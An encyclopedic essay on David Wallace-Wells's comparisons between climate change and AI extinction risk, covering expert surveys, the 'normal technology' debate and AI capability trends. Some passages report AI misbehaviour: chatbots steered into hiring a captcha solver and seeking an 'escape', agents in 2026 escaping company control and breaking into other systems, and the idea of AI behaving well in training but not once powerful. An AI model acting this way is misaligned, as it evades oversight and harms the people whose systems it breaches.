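# David Wallace-Wells on AI Risk and Climate Change

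## His climate writing and the terms of the comparison

David Wallace-Wells (born 1982) is an American journalist who became known for writing about climate change. Since 2023 he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI), and a few times he has compared the fear that AI might wipe out humanity with the damage that a warming climate does. These comparisons are usually a few sentences in a column or an answer in an interview, and they draw on views he developed over several years of climate reporting. Those views changed a good deal. He became famous in 2017 for describing how bad warming could get, and by 2022 he was reporting that scientists expected roughly half as much warming as they once had.

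### The 2017 essay and its critics

Wallace-Wells took a degree in history at Brown University and worked for eleven years at *New York* magazine, where he became deputy editor. In *A Familiar Disaster* (2026), a long interview with the climate organizer Adrienne Buller, he said he began to worry about climate change only around 2016, when he started reading new research that made the future look darker. He was drawn by "a speculative interest in the shape of the future," and environmentalism had little to do with it. In *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2019), the book that grew out of his best-known essay, he had written more bluntly that the world could lose much of what people call nature, as far as he cared, provided human life went on as before. This outlook makes AI a less surprising subject for him than it would be for a naturalist.

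The essay, also called "The Uninhabitable Earth," appeared in *New York* in July 2017 and became the most-read article in the magazine's history. Wallace-Wells described the possible effects of unchecked warming, including lethal heat in the tropics, failing harvests, unbreathable air, war and permanent economic loss. He said this was what would happen without aggressive action. *Our bleakest dystopias have not prepared us for Earth's actual future*, in the A.V. Club, quotes his explanation that the scenarios were unlikely to come true in full, "largely because the devastation along the way will shake our complacency." But he insisted that they, and not the present climate, were the baseline.

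This is an odd conditional forecast because the forecaster hopes to make it false. If readers become alarmed and governments cut emissions, the disaster does not happen, and it is hard to tell whether the warning was exaggerated or effective.

Wallace-Wells also told an interviewer that month that if there was a one percent chance that people had set off a chain reaction that could end the human race, the public ought to know about it. People who fear extinction from AI often use the same form of argument, saying that the risk is too grave to ignore even if it is small. Wallace-Wells was much less receptive when technology executives talked about extinction in 2023, probably because of how he judged the evidence.

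Many climate scientists disliked the essay. Climate Feedback, an organization that asks scientists to check press coverage, collected their reviews. The reviewers found that some statements misrepresented the research, that others lacked context, and that readers would probably draw a more extreme conclusion than the science supported. The climatologist Michael Mann objected to the "doomist framing," in remarks that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted, and warned that overstatement could make the problem look unsolvable. Mann and others also faulted the passage on methane escaping from the Arctic. At a public discussion with Mann in November 2017, Wallace-Wells said he would leave the methane out if he wrote the piece again.

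Wallace-Wells continued to defend the use of fear in climate writing. The New Republic reported at the time that research on the subject was mixed. People who feel that climate change is beyond their control may cope with fear by deciding that there is nothing to worry about. But John Cook, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, held that news of solutions alone leaves people without any sense of urgency. Wallace-Wells firmly agreed with Cook. He made the case for fear in *Time to Panic* (2019), which the *New York Times* published three days before his book came out that February, under a line saying that fear "may be the only thing that saves us."

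In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a severe report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming. Expert opinion then moved toward Wallace-Wells, according to *Facing the Climate Crisis* in The Nation, and Guernica noted that some of his old critics were now appearing beside him on television. Both accounts come from introductions to sympathetic interviews, and Mann remained critical. In a 2021 book, he acknowledged that the worst errors were largely gone but complained that the framing remained.

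The book treated extinction as an unlikely result of warming. "Annihilation is only the very thin tail of warming's very long bell curve," Wallace-Wells wrote, adding that the outcomes short of it were horrifying enough. He still wanted readers to consider the worst cases, arguing that high-end estimates mark the limits of the possible and that people who dismiss them begin to treat the likelier outcomes as extreme too.

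### From four or five degrees to two or three

The *Times* hired him in March 2022 to write for its magazine and start a weekly opinion newsletter. *Wallace-Wells to cover climate change and more for the NY Times* (Mariam Ahmed, 2022) listed the newsletter's subjects as climate change, technology, the future of the planet and related matters, a range broad enough to include AI.

His outlook was already changing, though unevenly. That same month Andrew Zuckerman interviewed him about his growing optimism, while in *New York* he was still complaining, in *Still Yawning at the Apocalypse* (2022), that the world ignored the UN's climate reports. He set out his new view in full that October in *Beyond Catastrophe* (2022), a long essay for the *Times* magazine. A few years earlier, Wallace-Wells wrote, most scientists had warned that business as usual would bring four or even five degrees Celsius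 of warming this century. With the world already 1.2 degrees hotter, they now thought warming of two to three degrees most likely. He credited the improved forecast to the falling price of renewable energy, a worldwide political mobilization, a clearer picture of the energy future and serious attention from world leaders. He allowed that warming could end up slightly below that range with much more effort, or slightly above it with slower action and bad luck.

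In a 2022 interview with the Boston radio station WBUR, he described the world to come as "post normal, post safe, and yet sub-apocalyptic." That is about the closest he has come to summarizing his position, and he has kept to it. He remained alarmed, writing in his July 2023 newsletter, *Floods, Heat, Smoke*, that warming was accelerating and that people were getting better at treating extreme weather as normal.

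In 2026 he told Buller that he kept finding himself shouting "there is still a climate crisis going on," and that the world was on track for the same future that had frightened activists before the pandemic. This is probably consistent with the 2022 essay, because the IPCC report that alarmed so many people in 2018 was largely about the gap between 1.5 and 2 degrees, and a world heading for two to three degrees would reach or pass the higher figure. He thought the change was that leaders had decided such a future was acceptable. He also conceded to his old critics that he had underrated how far people can adapt, and that he was no longer sure raising the alarm does much good.

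### What the 153 million deaths measure

Around 2019, Wallace-Wells often told audiences that the half degree between 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming would kill 150 million people through air pollution alone. On the Longform podcast, he called this twenty-five times the death toll of the Holocaust and said that people's eyes opened when they heard it.

The exact figure, 153 million, comes from a study by the climate scientist Drew Shindell and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change*. They compared two paths for this century's carbon emissions, one 180 gigatonnes lower than the other. Burning less coal, oil and gas also puts less soot and fewer ozone-forming gases into the air. The team estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 90 million early deaths worldwide by reducing exposure to fine particles, and about 60 million more by reducing ozone.

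These are deaths from breathing polluted air. The count excludes heat, flood and hunger, and the temperature is not really the cause either. The same cut in emissions could hold warming to 1.5 degrees, or to 2 degrees without any later effort to remove carbon from the atmosphere, and the air would be cleaner in both cases. When Wallace-Wells said on the podcast that the extra half degree "is going to kill" these people, he conflated the effects of burning fuel with the effects of warming.

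In the interview with Buller, he said that 153 million is almost certainly more than the direct effects of climate change will kill this century. He said the best modeling puts that toll considerably lower, though one can't rule anything out. He named no model and gave no number, and "direct effects" presumably excludes any wars that warming might help to start. He also said that perhaps ten million people a year already die from air pollution, and that most of the world treats this as background noise. (Spread evenly over eighty years, the 153 million deaths would add about 1.9 million a year.) He concluded that people may come to experience even serious climate disruption as "relatively trivial in the grand scheme of things."

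The death toll he once used to shock a room is less than 2 percent of the people now alive, whereas extinction would kill everyone. Any comparison between climate change and AI risk has to account for that difference.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A climate catastrophe is very large, lasting harm from warming, and it need not include extinction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance through a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Some people drew a sharp line between the two. Slate's *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (2017) describes a handful of research institutes, in Oxford, Berkeley and elsewhere, devoted to the danger of outright annihilation as opposed to "mere catastrophes like climate change."

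Extinction from warming remains what Wallace-Wells had called a thin tail, an unlikely outcome that has not been ruled out. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he had expected to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect like the one that reshaped Venus. He found good papers arguing that it could not happen on Earth, but he could not call the matter settled.

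Discussion of AI risk is mainly about the tail, the extreme outcomes such as human extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks. The fear of extinction is mostly about superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, argue that a mind's abilities do not determine what it wants. They say that most of the things an AI could want leave no place for happy, healthy people, and that an AI that behaves helpfully in training may pursue something different once it has the power to do so. Arc magazine sets out their reasoning, which depends on several steps that might not hold. For example, AGI might arrive but never lead to superintelligence, or a superintelligence might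 turn out to be controllable.

Wallace-Wells describes a climate catastrophe that is already under way. A reviewer of his book in the London Review of Books remarked that most of what he describes has already happened, including the more than nine thousand wildfires that California recorded in 2017. The contrast between a disaster in progress and a feared future event is an inference from reading his climate work beside his columns on AI, but others have drawn it explicitly. In May 2023, a group of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that the statement left out catastrophic climate change, which "has very likely already begun."

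Wallace-Wells has not always used these terms precisely. In his 2019 book he called climate change the biggest threat human life on the planet had ever faced, and elsewhere he has called it an existential threat. By the definitions above, most of what he feared was not existential.

### Silicon Valley in the 2019 book

Wallace-Wells was comparing fears of AI and climate change well before chatbots became popular. *The Uninhabitable Earth* has a chapter called "The Church of Technology," which, according to LitCharts' guide to the book, criticizes many leading technologists for worrying more about AI than about the climate. In the book, he described their attitude as "freaking out about 'existential risks' while simultaneously cultivating private exits from mortality." By "private exits" he meant the hope of uploading one's mind to a computer and living forever.

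He made the comparison more directly in *Tech billionaires could end climate change. So why aren't they?*, an undated video recorded some time after the 2016 election. He said technology founders want to be world-historical figures, so one would expect them to take on climate change. Instead, he said, they worry about problems of their own making, such as runaway AI, and "climate change is a much bigger problem than that." He considered it bigger because every political and social institution exists within a climate and is exposed when that climate changes.

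This argument about the size of the two dangers is weak, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would destroy the institutions too. It works only for someone who already thinks the AI scenario improbable, and Wallace-Wells gave no reason in the video for thinking so. His complaint about money and attention is stronger. He wanted the founders to put their wealth and talent into work such as removing carbon from the air, and a dollar spent on one danger can't be spent on the other, however likely each is.

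### His main statements on AI

- **March 2023:** a *New York Times* column, "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us."
- **June 2023:** an interview, Democracy Now!'s *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Us & Who Is Building It* (2023), in which he called for dealing with AI, like the climate crisis, in political terms.
- **August 2025:** a *Times* column making the case for AI as an ordinary technology.
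- **May 2026:** a *Times* column on the politics of AI and the public backlash he calls AI populism.

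## Expert surveys and measured warming: his doubts in 2023

### The March 2023 column

Wallace-Wells published "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us" in the *New York Times* on March 27, 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Carmona (2023) summarized the steps of the column's argument in Spanish for an economics institute at Mexico's national university.

Wallace-Wells began with news stories about chatbots that seemed to act on their own. One had hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to block bots. Another had written code to look for an "escape." People had steered the chatbots toward these actions in both cases. He connected the panic with what the Victorian critic John Ruskin called the pathetic fallacy, the habit of reading human feelings into things that have none.

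Then he turned to people who do expect disaster, some of whom were building the technology. Yudkowsky thought nobody could stop AI any longer and that humanity might not live to see what came next. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in 2015 that AI would lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies first. Surveys appeared to show similar fears among researchers generally. Wallace-Wells's colleague Ezra Klein had asked why anyone would keep working on something that might destroy them. Wallace-Wells answered that theology or myth lay behind some of the forecasts, and that expert opinion contained a mild form of millenarianism, the religious expectation that the world as we know it is about to end.

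Wallace-Wells then argued that climate change and the consequences of the COVID-19 pandemic were existential risks with better foundations. Neither is likely to end humanity, so "existential" is too strong, and the comparison is best read as a ranking of the evidence for each risk. He also conceded that people should not dismiss the AI dystopias, because that could make matters worse. Carmona ends more harshly, calling the fear of AI partly a product of Hollywood, but that may be Carmona's own interpretation.

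### What the researchers answered

In Carmona's account, 10 percent of experts think AI will wipe out or displace humanity, and 33 percent think it will make the world worse. The first figure is probably a misreading. AI Impacts, in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), lists the column among the articles that cited its results, and there 10 percent is a probability. It was the median answer to one question, so at least half of the people who answered put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. If instead 10 percent of researchers expected extinction, the other 90 percent might all think it impossible. (Nothing in the survey matches the 33 percent. The nearest figure is 31 percent, the average probability that respondents gave to bad and extremely bad outcomes together.)

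AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021 and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey with six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies, a rate of 15 percent. Both times, the researchers asked everyone to imagine machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They also asked respondents one of several questions about extinction, chosen at random.

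| Question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% (149 people) | 5% (1,321 people) |
| Chance of the same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI | 10% (162 people) | 10% (661 people) |
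| Chance of the same outcome from future AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 5% (655 people) |

On the first question, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance in 2022, and a quarter gave zero. In 2023 the share giving at least 10 percent fell to 38 percent. On the three extinction questions that year, that share ranged from 41 to 51 percent, depending on the wording.

Wallace-Wells cited the later survey in his August 2025 column. The paper came out in January 2024, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the fieldwork to October 2023, so the answers were nearly two years old when he cited them.

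The median estimate for humanity being destroyed through loss of control of AI was twice the median for destruction by AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, or might arise because people tend to find a specific story more believable than a vague one. The gap appeared again in 2023 with much larger groups, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

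Critics also questioned who had answered the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that AI ethics conferences were also top venues. Mitchell had ignored an invitation to take part, and guessed that people who get less email and want to make their voices heard, often junior people, were more likely to accept.

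Katja Grace, who led the surveys, answered such complaints in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," the organizers paid people to respond, and about 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey. Grace also checked the respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5 percent too. So committed worriers did not produce the headline result. But the same finding makes the result weaker as expert opinion, since people who have barely thought about a subject have no special knowledge of it and may well have picked up the number from the general culture.

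### Newer surveys

A team at University College London (UCL) asked a different question and got less alarming results. It surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, asked what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent put existential risk first. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks and 9 percent saw more risks than benefits. It also noted that the survey was done in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Grace pointed out that the response rate was 4 percent. The results of the two surveys are compatible, since a researcher may give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here.

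In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about the subject were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments. The second explanation would fit Wallace-Wells's suspicion of a belief that spreads among like-minded people.

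For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded, so these are not estimates of extinction risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies."

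By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose a slower one and 38 percent a faster one. The wording and samples may differ too much for an exact comparison, and researchers can want to slow down without expecting extinction. Still, the position that Wallace-Wells treated in 2023 as slightly religious is no longer unusual in the field.

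### Measurement and judgment

Wallace-Wells was right that the evidence for warming is of a better kind. Instruments on land, at sea and on satellites record it. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that people had warmed the planet by about 1.07 degrees Celsius by the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 degrees. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the surface has warmed, which a brighter sun would not cause.

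The 5 percent chance of extinction isn't based on any such measurement. The respondents were judging machines that nobody had built. Surveying more researchers would give a better estimate of what they think, but it wouldn't measure the risk the way thermometers measure temperature. In 2023, the middle half of the answers to the general extinction question still covered a range of 19 percentage points. Grace and colleagues also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower numbers.

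The respondents' forecasts of AI progress were unstable too. In 2022, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060; in 2023, the date was 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the respondents gave even odds by 2116. Grace has called the forecasts "rough estimates."

This is why the charge of millenarianism deserves some weight. When the evidence for a belief consists of people's judgments, as in an expert survey, anything that biases those people makes the evidence less reliable. Otherwise, believers' religious or literary motives are usually no argument against a belief, because it may be true anyway. A climate scientist may be drawn to apocalyptic ideas, for example, but that doesn't change the thermometer readings.

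The contrast is less sharp for the future climate. Warming in 2100 depends on how much fossil fuel people burn, and Wallace-Wells had become more hopeful mostly because of new expectations about energy and politics. Estimates of the wars or economic losses that warming might cause involve even more guesswork. Much of *The Uninhabitable Earth* was about those consequences, so the firm measurements supported only part of what he feared.

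Weak evidence also doesn't show that the danger is small. There was no superintelligence to study in 2023, so nobody could have measured how dangerous it would be, and the evidence would have been thin whether it would be deadly or harmless.

Wallace-Wells had reasoned this way in his climate writing, when he said the public ought to know about even a one percent chance of ending the human race. The median AI researcher's 5 percent is well above that threshold. So is the median of roughly 3 percent that AI experts gave for extinction from AI by 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that Saeri and colleagues cite. But the tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of about 0.4 percent, below the threshold.

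Wallace-Wells can fairly be defended on the grounds that the worst climate outcomes lie at the far end of a range whose middle scientists have studied closely, and follow from a process already under way, while the AI estimates have no measured middle. If a stated probability were enough by itself, any vivid enough prediction of doom would demand attention. This is a good reason to put little trust in the exact figure of 5 percent, but not to replace it with a number near zero, which would also be a guess. He seems to have seen this, since he conceded that people shouldn't dismiss these fears.

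### The "bait and switch"

He conceded less in June 2023, when he said on Democracy Now! that he was considerably more skeptical than others that an AI could outwit and outmaneuver humanity. He thought many technology executives were working from science fiction they had read before their teens. To him, the chatbots then available were "a search engine that makes mistakes all the time," and he saw no structural reason why the mistakes would stop. But he allowed that the tools might be very different in ten or fifteen years. That caveat matters because errors in an early product are weak evidence about the limits of later ones, and AI has become far more capable since.

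He added that many of the people most serious about AI didn't share the executives' fears. A quarter of respondents had indeed put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, but about half had put it at 10 percent or more.

Wallace-Wells then questioned the executives' motives. He called their warnings "a little bit of a bait and switch" that asked the public to imagine a science-fiction future and so drew attention away from bias, disinformation and other more immediate harms. He said an AI takeover of the nuclear arsenal was "almost too abstract to regulate," whereas lawmakers could do something about the more immediate problems.

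A bait and switch is a deliberate trick, which is hard to reconcile with the title of his column, in which the people building AI really do think it might destroy us. In the same interview, he described a "theological story" that many of the executives want to believe they are living in. If they believe it, they aren't deceiving anyone, though they may still be wrong and may still profit from the attention.

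In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball made a version of the charge that avoids this difficulty, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. A month earlier Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ball complained that journalists had hardly asked where such claims came from. He thinks the industry has spent years presenting its founders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that the founders now seem to believe it. As he sees it, the public then accepts what they say about the danger as well as the technology.

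But some of the people who share the fear have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and in September 2026 called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable." Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. The surveys are better evidence on this point than any famous person's opinion. When AI Impacts compared respondents in universities with those in industry, the median in both groups was at least 5 percent. Ball knows about Hinton but still holds that the industry has shaped how everyone thinks about the subject. That could be true, but it is hard to test, since any scientist who agrees with the warning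 can be counted as another example of the industry's influence.

The other part of the charge is that talk of extinction, whatever the motives behind it, crowds out work on present harms. Several academics have agreed with Wallace-Wells. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the literature on existential risk and concluded that its speculation hinders regulation of the harms AI already causes. They recommend studying how AI fits into society and spending less time on the worst it could conceivably do. AI researchers writing in Noema in 2023 also feared a distraction from surveillance, manipulation and military misuse, but they thought that work on these problems would also reduce the longer-term danger.

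Wallace-Wells had complained that researchers who warned of bias and disinformation couldn't get a hearing. The people who warned of extinction had the opposite complaint. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* opens by acknowledging "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI," and says it was written because the most severe ones are hard to talk about.

Most AI researchers seem to see no need to choose between worrying about existential risk and worrying about AI's other harms. In the 2023 survey, 86 percent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same of worsening economic inequality. Grace and colleagues also asked whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Some respondents read a definition that mentioned long-term existential risks, and others read the same definition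 with work on bias and fairness added. The choice of definition made no significant difference, and 70 percent of respondents wanted the research to have a higher priority.

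## AI as observed in use: his 2025 case for an ordinary technology

### The August 2025 column

In *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, his *New York Times* newsletter of August 20, 2025, Wallace-Wells looked at how people were using AI as well as at what researchers feared. He began with the disturbing results of Grace's 2023 survey and said the mood had changed since then. Talk about AI, he wrote, was leaving its "prophetic phase" and becoming more everyday. He thought the same had happened with nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, which he called "charismatic megatraumas."

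This is the column's only comparison with climate change, and it is about how people talk. He didn't say that any of these dangers had passed. His own climate writing had also become milder between the 2017 essay and the 2022 forecast, though he didn't mention it. But that change rested on progress in energy and politics. Nobody had made AI safer, and the calm about it in 2025 owed more to a disappointing product.

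Much of his evidence was about people who had changed what they said about AI. In January, Ord, the philosopher of existential risk, had described a "scaling paradox" in which language models kept improving, but each gain took so much more computing than the last that the returns looked poor. The economist Tyler Cowen and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, both enthusiasts, had begun to stress how hard it is to fit AI into human organizations. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told Patel that economic growth was a better measure of progress than AGI. Altman told CNBC that AGI was not "a superuseful term" and that he expected steady progress with no sudden jump.

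OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Altman had hyped it as a rising Death Star, but the reviews were poor. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, found it slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. Altman conceded that AI was in a bubble, though one that might leave useful things behind, as the railroad bubble had.

Wallace-Wells was less suspicious of these executives than he had been in 2023, when he called their warnings a bait and switch. Nadella and Altman still had products to sell, and a company that sells AI to offices may rather talk about growth than doom. He also noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had predicted superintelligence in a widely read 2024 essay, was now running a $1.5 billion AI hedge fund. But someone who expected superintelligence soon might well start such a fund.

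The figures on adoption and investment are better evidence. In some surveys, more than half of Americans had used AI tools, a level the internet reached only after the dot-com crash, and a third used AI every day. Students and teachers increasingly depended on it. Some analysts attributed as much as 60 percent of recent stock-market growth to AI-related companies. Spending on building data centers would probably soon exceed spending on building offices.

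Wallace-Wells distinguished two senses of "normal." In the first, AI is normal if it is "not superhuman," "not self-replicating" and "not self-liberated from oversight and control." In the second, it is normal in the way electricity and the internet are, "having utterly changed the world." He recalled that economists once considered the internet a dud, before it transformed shopping, entertainment, courtship and politics. He therefore described the promised future as "both farther off and already here."

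He ended by suggesting that the past year should perhaps reassure people that they weren't about to sleepwalk into Skynet, the machine intelligence that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. But he doubted that anyone had a clear idea of what was coming.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The column's main source was *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They argue that AI is a tool and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

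Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because it has to go through several steps, each of which can happen only so fast. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People then have to learn to use the products, and finally organizations, laws and professions have to change around them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) compares AI to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

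If this is right, a more capable model won't remove most of the obstacles, because they lie outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which would give society many chances to intervene. They find the idea of superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and they warn that drastic measures against it would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

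The argument doesn't depend on slow technical progress, and Wallace-Wells misapplied it when he counted the disappointment with GPT-5 among the signs that "normal" was becoming the conventional view. Three weeks later, Narayanan and Kapoor called it "strange" that the release had won them converts. They expected AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities grew fast, so neither a weak product nor a sudden breakthrough was a reason to change one's mind about their argument.

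That makes the thesis hard to refute with any test of ability. They call it almost tautological to anyone who shares their view of how technology spreads. But some of its claims could prove false, including the one about deployment and development.

### AI's abilities in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at in half its attempts. Task length is based on how long skilled people take to do the same work. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still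 growing exponentially. Models were stronger at coding, where a computer can check the answers, than at tasks that call for judgment.

Progress in mathematics was even more striking. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, wrote of "a massive explosion of mathematical outputs."

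Wallace-Wells had cited Patel as one of the enthusiasts who had become more cautious. In early 2026 Patel still thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He believes automated research would produce years of progress in a single year through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

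Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks AI research needs them less than mathematics does, because companies care much more about whether a training recipe works than about the theory behind it.

But some evidence about AI research goes against him. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that takes judgment, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They assigned open-ended research to AI agents, programs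 that carry out long tasks on their own, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Patel's best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. By his account, METR found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase was probably due to its own use of AI. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

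Specialists still disagree about how fast AI will advance. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Even 20 percent is high for something Wallace-Wells had described as a fading prophecy.

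### Agents outside their makers' control

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their AI agents had escaped the companies' control and broken into other organizations' computer systems (Futrelle 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). The first case disclosed happened during a test, before any customer was involved.

These events count against the first of Wallace-Wells's two senses of "normal," since the agents temporarily escaped oversight. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise with deployment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

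But they find support for another of their claims, that AI develops gradually enough for problems to appear early. The misbehavior became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the first case, was less reassured. Cotra wrote that later agents might hide better, and that there might then be no second warning as clear as this one.

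In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that people in his field used to say they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved great mathematical problems. He now thinks that "the wild prophecies have come true" and has no patience with colleagues who keep naming some further feat that must happen before they will worry. Wallace-Wells had paraphrased Nadella in nearly the same words, as wanting someone to wake him when world growth reached 10 percent. Growth is nowhere near that, so Nadella's test has not been met, though Aaronson thinks the computer scientists' test has.

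### How the column has aged

Wallace-Wells described the mood of August 2025 accurately, but it didn't last as he expected. Within about a year, people were making prophecies about AI again, including some he had cited as having calmed down. The reception of GPT-5 was a poor guide to what models would soon be able to do. Ord may have been right that each gain takes more resources than the last, but large gains still came. METR's results fit Altman's description of a steady climb quite well, although the climb is far steeper than "normal" suggests.

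His point about obstacles to AI's use has held up better. Patel (2026) changed his mind about superintelligence, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* he called it "totally wrong" to think that current systems could automate all white-collar work, because they still lack basic abilities to learn. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) thinks people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, even a boring one. Kapoor and colleagues still hold that society will change at the speed of people and organizations.

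In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

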